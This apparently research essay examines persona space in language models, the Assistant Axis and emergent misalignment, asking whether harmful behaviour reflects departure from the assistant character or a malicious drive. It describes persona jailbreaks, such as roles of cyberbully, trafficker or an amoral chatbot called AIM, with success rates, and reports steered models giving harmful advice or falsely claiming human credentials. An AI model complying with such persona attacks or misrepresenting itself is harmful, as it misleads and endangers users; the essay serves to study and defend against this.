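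In real models, the default assistant is already close to this floor. Lu and colleagues report that their models gave harmful answers to 0.5 to 4.5% of harmful questions without a jailbreak. A character kinder than the assistant can therefore lower the rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, while a crueler one can raise it by more than 95. Developers also chose the assistant's traits partly to keep harmful answers rare, so moving away from the assistant in almost any direction is more likely to increase harm than reduce it.

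A correlation between distance and harm is therefore weak evidence for either reading. Lu and colleagues say only that deviation from the assistant "opens up the possibility" of harmful traits, which is a claim about the range of possible characters, not that distance itself is harmful. Comparing characters at the same distance is more informative. Lu and colleagues mention one such pair, an angel and a demon, and the demon leads to more harmful answers. To test the distance reading directly, researchers would also need to know where the angel falls on the misbehavior direction.

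### A lost protection and a separate driver

Two causes could also work together to produce misbehavior. Leaving the assistant persona might remove a protection, such as the habit of refusing dangerous requests, while a separate malicious character causes the harm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report changes of both kinds. After misaligning four open models, they found stronger features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weaker features for safety and assistant identity.

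A simple formula shows why this possibility is easy to miss. Let m be the strength of the malicious character and g the strength of the protection, both between 0 and 1, and let the rate of harmful answers be:

harm = m × (1 − g)

For a well-behaved model with m = 0.1 and g = 0.9, the rate of harm is 1%. Removing the protection alone (g = 0) raises it to 10%, and so does raising the malicious drive alone (m = 1). Changing both raises it to 100%. If one researcher starts from that fully misaligned model and restores the protection to g = 0.9, while another starts from the same model and reduces the malicious drive to m = 0.1, both will see harm fall by 90%. Each might conclude that they had found the cause.

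The method for finding features can also hide one of the two causes. In their first study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues examined the sparse-autoencoder latents whose activity increased most after training on bad advice, and found latents for misaligned personas. This method would miss a latent that protects against misalignment and became less active during training. The title of OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, gives this other half of the explanation.

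To separate the causes, researchers would have to change each one alone, then both together, in a model that has not undergone harmful training. If the effects are independent, changing both should increase harm by about the sum of the separate effects. In the example above, each change alone adds 9 percentage points, but both together add 99 rather than about 18.

Beckmann and Butlin consider whether persona space contains stable regions, or basins of attraction, each corresponding to a coherent character. If the assistant and the evil persona are such regions, a model pushed partway out of the assistant's region might settle into either one. As steering became stronger, individual answers would then tend to be clearly benign or clearly malicious, with few in between. If the direction is instead a continuous scale, most answers should become gradually worse. The average misalignment score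 could rise smoothly in both cases, so researchers would need to look at how individual answers are distributed to tell the two apart.

### A changed assistant

The distance reading treats the assistant as a fixed character that a model can leave. Fine-tuning could instead change the assistant itself, so that the character who answers is still the assistant but has worse traits. This is how Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in their persona selection model, which has four parts:

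- Pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas, including competing hypotheses about what the assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative.
- Post-training updates this distribution by treating each training example as evidence. If developers train on a prompt x and an answer y, hypotheses that predict y gain weight, and hypotheses that predict the opposite lose it.
- The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which version of the assistant appears.
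- The assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the system behaves, so a good way to predict its behavior is to ask what the assistant would do.

The updating step resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose a network initially gives 94% of the weight to a careful helper, 5% to a well-meaning but careless programmer and 1% to a saboteur. Their chances of adding an unrequested security flaw to code are 1%, 30% and 60%. After one training example with such a flaw, the weights are 31%, 49% and 20%. After two, they are about 1%, 55% and 44%. After ten, the saboteur has more than 99% of the weight. If a user asks for flawed code to teach a class, all three characters are about equally likely to supply it, so the weights hardly change. Betley and colleagues found the same pattern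 with their teaching control.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the careless programmer and the saboteur were equally likely to write the flaw, the careless programmer would keep five times the saboteur's weight no matter how many examples the network saw. Training would then produce an assistant that is careless but not malicious.

A reader raised a similar objection in the online discussion of the essay, arguing that most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean well, so the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Marks and colleagues replied that the training examples look egregious or malicious because the code adds a vulnerability for no apparent reason. One participant estimated that about a sixth of the examples contain an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. The reader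 answered that real programmers often run this command just to make error messages go away. The essay's explanation therefore depends on how strongly such flaws are linked to malice in the pretraining text.

Training a model to use archaic bird names made it answer other questions as if it lived in the 19th century. For example, it claimed that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain this as an increase in the weight of hypotheses that place the assistant in the 19th century. The example shows that an assistant can change a great deal without becoming malicious.

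Marks and colleagues do not claim that the assistant is one coherent persona across all contexts or that a model always stays in character. They think the strictest version of the idea, in which fine-tuning is equivalent to updating on evidence, is somewhat too strong for the available evidence.

Under the persona selection model, the assistant can also change without training. Marks and colleagues use this model to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a prompt contains many examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests. They argue the examples are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything. The language model still plays the assistant, but the prompt has changed the traits it gives that character. Knowing whether a prompt or training caused a shift therefore doesn't establish whether the model left the assistant persona or changed it.

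Longer training could change the assistant more gradually. A commenter on the essay quoted AI 2027, a scenario about the future of AI, in which training on long tasks slowly changes what a model means by "honest". The model stops counting convenient phrasing, or claims it is unsure of, as dishonest. It would still describe itself as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

The distinction between leaving and changing affects how researchers should measure distance. Return to the characters in the worked example, and let the played characters average (4, 0). If fine-tuning makes the model abandon the assistant and answer as the demon by default, its new default is at (4, 3). A researcher who then recomputes the Assistant Axis in the fine-tuned model gets:

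new default − average character = (4, 3) − (4, 0) = (0, 3)

The recomputed axis measures harm and no longer measures departure from the original assistant at all.

Now suppose that fine-tuning adds (0, 3) to every character, including the default. The new default is at (0, 3), where the careless adviser was, and the average character is at (4, 3). The recomputed axis is (−4, 0), the same as before, although every character has become more harmful. Beckmann and Butlin point out that some common fine-tuning methods can have this effect because they can learn to add the same vector to the activations on every pass. To detect either kind of change, researchers need to use the original model's axis and compare the positions of the default and the other characters before and after training.

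A model that gives harmful answers in the assistant's usual voice is not always playing a different character. Marks and colleagues compare a model with the author of a story in which someone claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake, or may not know the boiling point. Likewise, a model that gives wrong medical advice could be playing a careless adviser, or a careful one with too little knowledge. Checking whether the model answers the question correctly in another setting would help tell the two explanations apart.

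### Tests that separate the readings

Most successful steering and deletion experiments fit both readings, because they use a direction that mixes departure with harm. In the worked example, subtracting the whole demon-minus-default vector from the demon turns it back into the default assistant. Deleting the direction from the careless adviser also reduces its harm score from 3 to 1.92, although the adviser never departed from the assistant's manner.

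A better test splits the misbehavior direction w into two parts. If a is a vector of length 1 along the Assistant Axis, then:

departure part = (w·a)a
remainder = w − (w·a)a

Researchers can then steer with each part separately or remove it. Subtracting the demon's departure of 4 leaves (0, 3), a calm and dangerous adviser, while subtracting its harm of 3 leaves (4, 0), a harmless bard. With real models, the remainder can include differences in style or format as well as harm. The default assistant's projection on the axis also may not be zero, so setting the departure part to the default's usual value is a better test than deleting it.

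Steering the default assistant away from misbehavior will show very little, because its rate of harm is already close to zero. Steering a kind character who is far from the assistant, such as an angel, is more informative. If the direction measures harm, pushing the angel away from the misbehavior end should make it kinder but leave it an angel. If the direction measures distance from the assistant, the same push should turn the angel back into an ordinary assistant.

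Self-description is weaker evidence, since a malicious character may lie about itself, but it can still show whether a model that behaves badly continues to present itself as the assistant. Weckauff and colleagues found that some of their fine-tuned models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems.

Researchers should also run these tests separately on directions from different kinds of training data. Li and colleagues found almost no overlap between the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code in one model, so the tests could give different results for each. In that case, neither reading would hold in general.

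| Test | Good-versus-bad reading | Distance reading | Result that would suggest another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the position of kind characters far from the assistant | At or below the default assistant | Close to the villains | They lack the assistant's protection but show no malicious drive (lost protection plus separate driver) |
| Find the position of harmful answers in the assistant's own manner | High | Close to the default assistant | Such answers become common after training, while played characters behave as before (changed assistant) |
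| Steer the default assistant toward misbehavior | More malice, possibly while still identifying as an AI assistant | New identities and styles, with harm in only some answers | Little harm until researchers also weaken the protection (lost protection plus separate driver) |
| Steer a kind, distant character away from misbehavior | Kinder, but still in character | Returns to the ordinary assistant | Becomes more cautious but stays in character (lost protection plus separate driver) |
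| Remove only the departure part from a misaligned model | Harm remains | Most harm disappears | Removing either part alone eliminates most harm (lost protection plus separate driver) |
| Remove only the remainder from a misaligned model | Most harm disappears | Harm remains | Harm remains whichever part researchers remove (a cause outside the direction) |
| Ask a misaligned model to describe itself | Malicious, unless it lies | Someone other than an AI assistant | Still an aligned AI assistant, despite its harmful answers (changed assistant) |

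## Maps of the characters a model can play

To test whether the shared misbehavior direction reflects departure from the default assistant persona, researchers need to measure that departure without relying on misbehavior itself. Lu and colleagues built such a measure in January 2026 by recording activations while three open chat models played several hundred characters. The models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their maps show how the characters differ from one another and where the default assistant falls among them.

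### From 275 roles to a cloud of points

Lu and colleagues developed a list of 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. The list includes occupations such as consultant, human types such as hermit, and non-human characters such as ghost and hive. For each role, Claude also wrote five system prompts that instruct a model to be that character. Lu and colleagues then generated 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.

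Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 5 × 240 = 1,200 answers per role. For the default assistant, Lu and colleagues collected another 1,200 answers to the same questions, some with no system prompt and some with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged how well each answer expressed the role. Some answers were fully in character and never mentioned being an AI. In others, the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. Lu and colleagues discarded the remaining answers, in which the model refused or ignored the role. For each of the other two groups that had at least ten answers, they averaged the model's middle-layer activations over all the words of the answers to get a role vector. One role could therefore produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

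There were 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. Since there were only 275 roles, at least 173, 188 and 102 of these vectors, respectively, came from answers in which the model still called itself an AI.

Lu and colleagues then subtracted the average role vector from each one and ran principal component analysis on the results. They left the default assistant out of this calculation and projected it onto the components afterwards.

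### What separates the characters

Four components explain 70% of the variance among Gemma's role vectors, compared with 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. The models' activations have thousands of dimensions, so the characters differ mostly along a small number of directions. On 18,777 answers to prompts from a collection of real conversations, the components of persona space accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers.

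The first component has similar characters at its ends in all three models:

| Model | Five most extreme roles at the assistant-like end | Five most extreme roles at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster | Bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic |
| Qwen 3 32B | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor |
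| Llama 3.3 70B | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | Ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard |

Lu and colleagues measured this agreement by computing the cosine between every role vector and the component in each model, then correlating the cosines between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models.

The later components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective characters (hive, swarm) to individual ones (teenager, amateur), and the correlation between the two models is 0.89. In Gemma, it runs from chefs and bartenders to theorists and synthesizers. On the third component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama falls to 0.56, and Gemma's is nearly unrelated to both.

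Lu and colleagues located the default assistant on each component by setting the lowest-scoring role to 0 and the highest to 1. The default was 0.03 from one end of the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other nine they checked. They conclude that the first component roughly measures similarity to the assistant.

Few of the characters at the end farthest from the assistant are villains. Of those in the table, only the trickster has an obvious reason to harm anyone, and Beckmann and Butlin list both a demon and a sage at that end. The roles at the assistant-like end, such as reviewer and examiner, are sober and professional but not especially virtuous. A scale from good to bad should have put healers or saints there instead.

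In Qwen, the third principal component shows a contrast that looks more moral, with the caregiver, counselor, empath, idealist and healer at one end and the hacker, spy, saboteur, smuggler and robot at the other. Lu and colleagues tentatively label it empathetic versus blunt. Principal components are at right angles, so in this model the difference between carers and criminals is largely separate from the difference between assistant-like and theatrical characters, and it accounts for less of the variance. The default assistant is not close to the caring end. However, this interpretation relies on the ten most extreme roles, and one of them, the robot, does not fit the criminal group.

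### Defining the Assistant Axis

The first component inspired the simpler Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues computed at every layer as:

v = d − m

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default assistant's mean activation and the average of the role vectors for fully in-character answers. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.60 at every layer in all three models, and above 0.71 at the middle layer. At a cosine of 0.71, only about half of the axis's squared length lies along the first component. The rest may include other features that distinguish the default from every played character, such as talking about being an AI.

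The default assistant scores high on the Assistant Axis by construction. Its projection exceeds the average character's by:

d·v − m·v = (d − m)·v = |v|²

The default assistant can never score below the average character on the Assistant Axis, because of how the axis is defined. The same would be true of any character, so a researcher could define a "bard axis" on which the bard scores higher than average. Because bards are at the far end of the first component, that axis might match the component about as well as the Assistant Axis does, but with the opposite sign. The match therefore shows that the assistant is an extreme character in persona space, but it doesn't show that persona space is organized around the assistant. The 0.03 result is better evidence of the assistant's position, because the default assistant was not used to define the first component.

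In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of Llama 3.3, Lu and colleagues found that the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from others, and the default assistant was not at either end. They therefore recommend the contrast vector for other models. But a contrast vector can be computed for any model, even one whose characters differ mainly in some other way, so obtaining an Assistant Axis is not evidence that departure from the assistant is the main difference between characters.

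The published claim about the Assistant Axis has become narrower. The January abstract calls it the leading component of persona space. In the abstract for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, Lu and colleagues claim only to have found such an axis in the activation space of several models, and they drop a sentence about finding it in pre-trained models. Their accompanying lay summary describes it as "one particular direction" in persona space. Anthropic keeps a version of the stronger claim in its own summary, that the axis aligns with the primary axis of variation.

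The narrower wording fits the Llama 3.1 result better, but that result was already in an appendix to the January version. The ICML abstract is also shorter overall, so Lu and colleagues may have been saving space.

### Mapping traits instead of roles

Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 character traits, using Chen and colleagues' method for persona vectors. For each trait, the models gave 2,400 answers to prompts that encouraged it and 2,400 to prompts that suppressed it. Lu and colleagues kept the traits for which enough prompt pairs produced answers that differed by at least 50 points on the judge's 100-point scale.

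This design pairs each trait with its own opposite, such as impolite with polite, so the vectors do not share the helpful-assistant baseline that may inflate the overlap between the evil and sycophancy vectors.

Trait space is also fairly simple. Gemma and Qwen need four components to explain 70% of the variance, and Llama needs seven. The first component was similar across models, with correlations above 0.81, and had these traits at its ends:

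| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Methodical, calm, conscientious, moderate, structuralist | Edgy, whimsical, mercurial, zealous, goofy |
| Qwen 3 32B | Calm, solemn, serious, methodical, conscientious | Mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent, manic |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic, earnest | Flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty, bitter |

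Lu and colleagues see the traits they would expect of an assistant on one side of the trait map and traits that developers would discourage on the other. They take this as support for the idea that resemblance to the assistant matters to how models represent character. The pattern could also reflect a good-versus-bad scale, because developers want an assistant to be conscientious and not bitter. The trait map alone cannot distinguish these explanations because it doesn't show where the default assistant falls.

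Some of the individual traits, such as whimsy, goofiness and solemnity, are neither virtues nor vices. In Gemma and Qwen, the component looks like a scale of temperament, from regulated to reactive. Llama's version has more moral content, and Lu and colleagues describe it as running from agreeable to antagonistic. But none of the 15 traits at the reactive or antagonistic end is cruelty or dishonesty, so even Llama's component doesn't clearly measure malice.

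As with roles, kindness is more visible on a later component in Qwen. The third trait component has benevolent, forgiving and empathetic at one end, and cynical, callous, esoteric, specialized and erudite at the other. Lu and colleagues interpret it as accessible versus erudite, with a colder tone at the erudite end.

A more direct test compares the Assistant Axis itself with the trait vectors. In Qwen, the traits at the assistant end included transparent, grounded and flexible, and those at the other end included enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. The axis appears to measure mostly manner, since someone can be enigmatic and dramatic without wishing anyone harm. Of these traits, subversive is the closest to misconduct.

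The assistant is also a somewhat different character in each model. The traits closest to the default activation included calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and patient and diplomatic in Llama. Distance from the default therefore starts from a different point in each model, which may be why Llama's trait component looks more like a scale of agreeableness.

### The axis before post-training

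Lu and colleagues also tested whether these directions exist before developers train a model to be an assistant. For Gemma, they recorded the base model's activations on text that the chat model had written in its various roles. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the default assistant's answers were again at one end of the first component.

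The base model read these answers but did not write them. The result shows that it already distinguished a consultant's prose from a ghost's in much the same way as the chat model, not that it had an assistant character of its own. It also suggests that the first component describes the kind of speaker a text implies. A component may also reflect differences in writing style, because each role vector averages activations over different words. Nadaf's comparison of two speakers used identical text.

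Lu and colleagues used steering to test whether the Assistant Axis influences what a base model writes. They extracted the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. Base models do not take turns in a conversation, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions per opening at each steering strength and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify them.

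Steering toward the assistant end made the speakers in these completions more likely to be therapists, consultants or others in supportive or professional work. Mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose fell significantly in both models. The speakers described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less energetic, outgoing, anxious and stubborn, and Llama's became less creative and curious.

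Lu and colleagues infer that the axis mainly comes from helpful, harmless human characters in the pretraining text and later gains other associations, such as being an AI. A base model has no default assistant to depart from, so there the axis can only measure resemblance to a kind of person. That person is kinder than average, which supports a moral component. But the loss of curiosity or religious purpose has nothing to do with harm, so the axis is not purely a scale from good to bad. The completions are also self-descriptions, and a speaker who claims to be kind may not act kindly.

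The first component had a slightly different effect from the Assistant Axis on the base version of Gemma. It increased professional occupations more, reduced mental-health occupations, and leaned slightly toward conscientiousness over agreeableness in its effect on traits. Some of the kindness in the Assistant Axis may therefore be in the part that it does not share with the first component. Steering Llama 3.1 with the first component gave ambiguous results, as expected, since that component does not separate assistant-like characters in that model.

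### How the list of characters shapes the map

The order of the components depends on which characters are in the collection. Suppose that a fraction p of the characters are theatrical and the rest are plain, with the two groups a distance D apart. Suppose also that a fraction q are cruel, and that cruel and kind characters are a distance H apart in an unrelated direction. The two differences contribute:

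variance from theatricality = p(1 − p)D²

variance from cruelty = q(1 − q)H²

If D = H = 1, with half of the characters theatrical and a tenth cruel, the variances are 0.25 and 0.09, so theatricality comes first. Swapping these proportions puts cruelty first, even though the model is the same.

Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the list of characters that Lu and colleagues used, so the map may reflect one language model's idea of what characters exist. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their set is probably incomplete and suspect that some dimensions of persona are missing. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of characters can matter. It applies the same centering and principal components to characters chosen because they are deceptive or honest, or sycophantic or not, and tests position on the first component as a score for those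 behaviors. When the characters are chosen for deception or honesty, a researcher would have reason to expect the first component to measure deception.

The judging step could also bias the analysis toward finding an assistant-like component. Many of the role vectors come from answers in which the model still identified as an AI, and these are almost necessarily closer to the default. Mixing them with vectors from fully in-character answers makes the collection vary in how much of the assistant remains. Running the analysis on only the fully in-character vectors would show how much this matters. A model may also refuse some malicious roles, and the filter would then remove the characters needed to test a good-versus-bad scale.

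The Assistant Axis is less sensitive to which roles researchers pick from the list. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris rebuilt it in Qwen with a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. Their version had a cosine of 0.964 with the published axis, almost the same as the 0.969 between two independent runs of their own procedure. However, a random sample keeps the biases of the full list, so this result doesn't show that the axis is free of them.

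*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a still smaller set, contrasting the assistant with just four characters. It runs each prompt once with no system prompt and once in character. It also warns that a direction can move activations along such an axis simply because the two have a high cosine, whatever the direction means, so it compares its steering results with those from control directions matched in geometry.

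Every point on the map except the default is also a performance that a system prompt requested, and a larger list would not change that. No point represents a model that gives harmful advice in the assistant's own voice, like the careless adviser in the earlier worked example, or a character that a model adopted without being told to. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas. They cite experiments in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. They also cite a case in which an assistant playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, but a model trained more deeply into the character did not.

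If this distinction is right, many of the mapped characters are the assistant playing a role, and a misaligned model could be in a region that no prompted role reaches. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, since it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

### One model, different assistants by language

Lu and colleagues worked in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to translate 30 roles and 50 questions into 30 other languages, then extracted a separate Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B for each language. The cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

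Random error in the measurements cannot account for the low figures. Two independent extractions in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886, and two in English had a cosine of 0.969. If both languages had the same underlying axis, errors of this size would give an expected cosine of about:

√(0.886 × 0.969) ≈ 0.93

The similarity was closely related to how common a language is on the web, which Yoo and colleagues estimated from its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive. It averaged 0.846 for the most common languages, 0.777 for the middle group and 0.577 for the rarest. Rare languages are split into more and shorter tokens, which explained some of the difference, but the relationship remained after Yoo and colleagues controlled for tokenization.

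The judge might also have distorted the comparison, because it rated 82% of answers in common languages as fully in character but only 38% in rare ones. When Yoo and colleagues removed the filter and averaged every answer, the relationship was almost unchanged. They also reproduced the main trends in Gemma and, more weakly, in Llama. But no human checked the translations, which could be worse in rarer languages.

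Chinese is an exception. It is common on the web, but its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English axis and an average of 0.509 with the axes of the other languages. The default assistant and the played characters were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may have an additional rule-following component, because Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese. They did not test this explanation directly.

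Despite these differences, the axes have similar meanings in most languages. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to write. In 30 of the 31 languages, the word most associated with the assistant end was a plural noun for something offered or prescribed, usually "recommendations" or "policies". The most frequent words at the other end were Chinese literary terms such as "eternal" (27 languages) and "forever" (14 languages), along with German erotic vocabulary. None of them was a word for cruelty or crime. This fits the distance reading better than the good-versus-bad reading, although a list of words is a crude summary of a direction.

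The cross-language results also complicate the distance reading, because there is no single default to measure from. When Yoo and colleagues projected ordinary assistant answers in each language onto the English axis, the answers in rarer languages were closer to the role-playing end, even though the model was not playing a role. The assistant character may be weaker in those languages, so that a smaller push would displace it, or the English axis may partly measure features of English answers. Steering away from the assistant with a language's own axis produced harmful help slightly more often than steering with the English axis, by 2.1 percentage points on average, so the choice of axis has some effect on behavior.

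Position on the axis also depends on whose words the model is processing. Beckmann and Butlin replayed a conversation in which a user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to claim that it is conscious. In one version, they kept the activations near the assistant end while the model wrote its replies but did not change them while it read the user's messages. The positions during the user's messages were almost the same with and without this intervention, although the model replied as very different characters. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those messages. The experiment was small and they describe it as preliminary, but it is a reason to measure departure only on text that the model writes.

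## What happens when a model moves away from the assistant character

To study how a model's behavior changes as it moves through persona space, Lu and colleagues pushed the activations of Gemma, Qwen and Llama along the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average played character to the default assistant. They also tracked the models' positions during simulated conversations and tested whether keeping a model near the assistant end prevents harm.

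### Steering away from the assistant

For the first steering test, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Models usually accept these roles while still calling themselves an AI, so a loss of that identity is easy to see. They combined four prompts for each role with five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?". Another model, DeepSeek-V3, classified each answer as coming from an AI assistant, a human, a nonhuman entity with an invented name, or a mystical speaker.

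All three models took on new identities more often when steered away from the assistant. Llama did so most often, and its new identities were evenly split between human and nonhuman. Gemma seldom claimed to be human and tended to use names that suggested software or spirits. Qwen usually took on a human identity. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, unsteered Qwen named the Alibaba laboratory that built it, while steered Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. As a debugger, steered Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience.

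Stronger steering often replaced these people with a theatrical voice. Llama, playing a planner, called itself Ka'zion and spoke of the whispers of the cosmos. Anthropic suggests that the mystical style may be an extreme form of "average role-playing". That would make sense, since the far end of the axis is an average of several hundred characters, many of them ghosts, bards and prophets.

Very few of the steered answers that Lu and colleagues print are malicious. The most sinister comes from Gemma, which answers as a psychologist who dissects people "not with steel, but with observation". Some answers could still do harm by misleading people. For example, Qwen, answering as a nutritionist, claimed to be a registered dietitian, which a user might believe. But the judge's categories did not include malice, and a model has little chance to be cruel when asked its name. The experiment shows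 that the axis controls identity and manner, but it is only weak evidence that moving away from the assistant is harmless.

### Steering toward the assistant during an attack

The second steering test used jailbreaks that work by changing the model's character. Each one pairs a system prompt for a harmful persona, such as a cyberbully or a human trafficker, with a question suited to that persona. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs, covering 44 kinds of harm, from a dataset that Shah and colleagues published in 2023. The attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without the persona prompt, the models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of the questions. DeepSeek-V3 again judged the answers, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers.

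Steering toward the assistant significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers. Some models refused slightly more often, but models usually still answered and redirected the question to something harmless. In the role of an eco-extremist, the unsteered Llama recommended vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered version recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. Some steered answers missed the point, as when a user asked Qwen, playing a hacker, how to avoid detection on unsecured systems and it recommended strong passwords. Others were still partly harmful. When a user asked Llama, playing a stubborn scientist, how to get the results he wanted, it still explained how to design an experiment that would confirm his hypothesis, though in a much blander tone.

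Steering away from the assistant made the attacks only slightly more successful, and at high strengths it degraded the text. The increase may have been small partly because the attacks already worked most of the time. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports a test in which attacks had a lower success rate before steering. Yoo, Rozen and Harris attacked Qwen3-32B in nine languages with a prompt that assigns the role of an amoral chatbot called AIM. The model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of harmful requests without steering, 22.9% when steered toward the assistant and 57.7% when steered away from it.

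The push away from the assistant was weaker than the push toward it (a coefficient of 0.50 against 0.75), but that alone is unlikely to explain an increase of 6.6 points against a decrease of 28.2. More likely, the jailbreak had already displaced the assistant. If distance itself caused harm, pushing the model further should have kept adding to it. The small increase fits better with the idea that the assistant character protects against harm, because a further push would then have little protection left to remove.

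The attacks were chosen because they change the persona, so these results may not apply to attacks that work in other ways. Both of Lu and colleagues' steering tests included a role prompt, so neither shows how an ordinary assistant would answer harmful questions if steering alone moved it away from the assistant character.

The protection may also depend on more than having the traits of a good assistant. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a conscientious and agreeable personality, which sounds much like the assistant's. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time when a system prompt described this personality, and 81.8% of the time when steering induced it at a strength chosen so that it showed equally strongly on harmless prompts. The paper's explanation is that adding the direction for conscientiousness suppressed refusals because, of the traits tested, its direction pointed most strongly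 against the refusal direction in this model.

Persona-based jailbreaks can also look like movement toward evil. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* found that, in a model fine-tuned to be evil, successful jailbreaks of this kind raised the model's projection on an evil persona vector, while failed direct requests left it near its usual level. Persona vectors usually contrast a trait with a helpful assistant, so the result fits movement either toward evil or away from the assistant.

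### Drift during ordinary conversations

A model can also leave the assistant's usual range without an attack. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each domain, they wrote five user profiles, such as a graduate student struggling with perfectionism, and generated 20 topics per profile, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran the experiment three times, with a different frontier model (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5) playing the user each time. The model under study had no system prompt. At each turn, the researchers averaged its activations over its reply and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis.

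Coding conversations and most writing conversations stayed within the assistant's range. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved far toward the role-playing end. This pattern appeared in all three models and with all three simulated users, although the details differed. Llama drifted most in discussions of AI subjectivity. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because the users had asked for particular creative voices.

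Lu and colleagues then looked for what in a user's message predicts the model's next position. For each model, they converted about 15,000 messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and fitted a regression to them. The embeddings explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

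| Messages followed by replies near the assistant | Messages followed by replies far from it |
|---|---|
| Requests for bounded tasks, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on the model's own processes |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe its experiences |
| Editing and refinement | Requests for a specific authorial voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosure of emotional vulnerability |

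These results suggest that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, rather than on a gradual movement over many turns, as the word "drift" implies. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because each message also depends on the conversation before it.

None of the messages in the right-hand column asks for harm, yet even a user's account of shaking hands in a pottery class moved a model away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. The axis therefore seems to respond to how personal or expressive a reply is, not to malice. For these conversations, Lu and colleagues reported positions on the axis but not the rate of harmful answers, so the averages do not show how often drift led to harm.

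### Distance in one turn and harm in the next

Lu and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether distance from the assistant character is linked to harm. In the first turn, a system prompt assigned the model one of the 275 roles, and a user asked one of 10 harmless questions unrelated to the role. This gave 2,750 openings. The researchers recorded where each first reply fell on the Assistant Axis.

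In the second turn, the user asked a harmful question, such as what strategies the model uses to make a ransomware attack succeed. Lu and colleagues tried 440 of these questions after each opening, for a total of 1.21 million combinations, and calculated the percentage of harmful answers for each opening. They measured the model's position before the harmful question appeared, so the content of a harmful answer could not affect the measurement.

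Openings further from the assistant led to more harm, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a straight-line relationship explains:

0.39² ≈ 0.15 and 0.52² ≈ 0.27

Distance therefore accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation in harm between openings, which is a moderate relationship. The 2,750 openings are not independent because they come from only 275 roles, but a correlation of 0.39 would be about seven standard errors from zero even with 275 data points.

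A correlation of this size does not require distant characters to be worse on average. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that harm at distance x is spread evenly between −x and x, so cruel and kind characters are equally common at every distance. A study records negative harm as zero. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then:

covariance of distance and recorded harm = 1/48 ≈ 0.021

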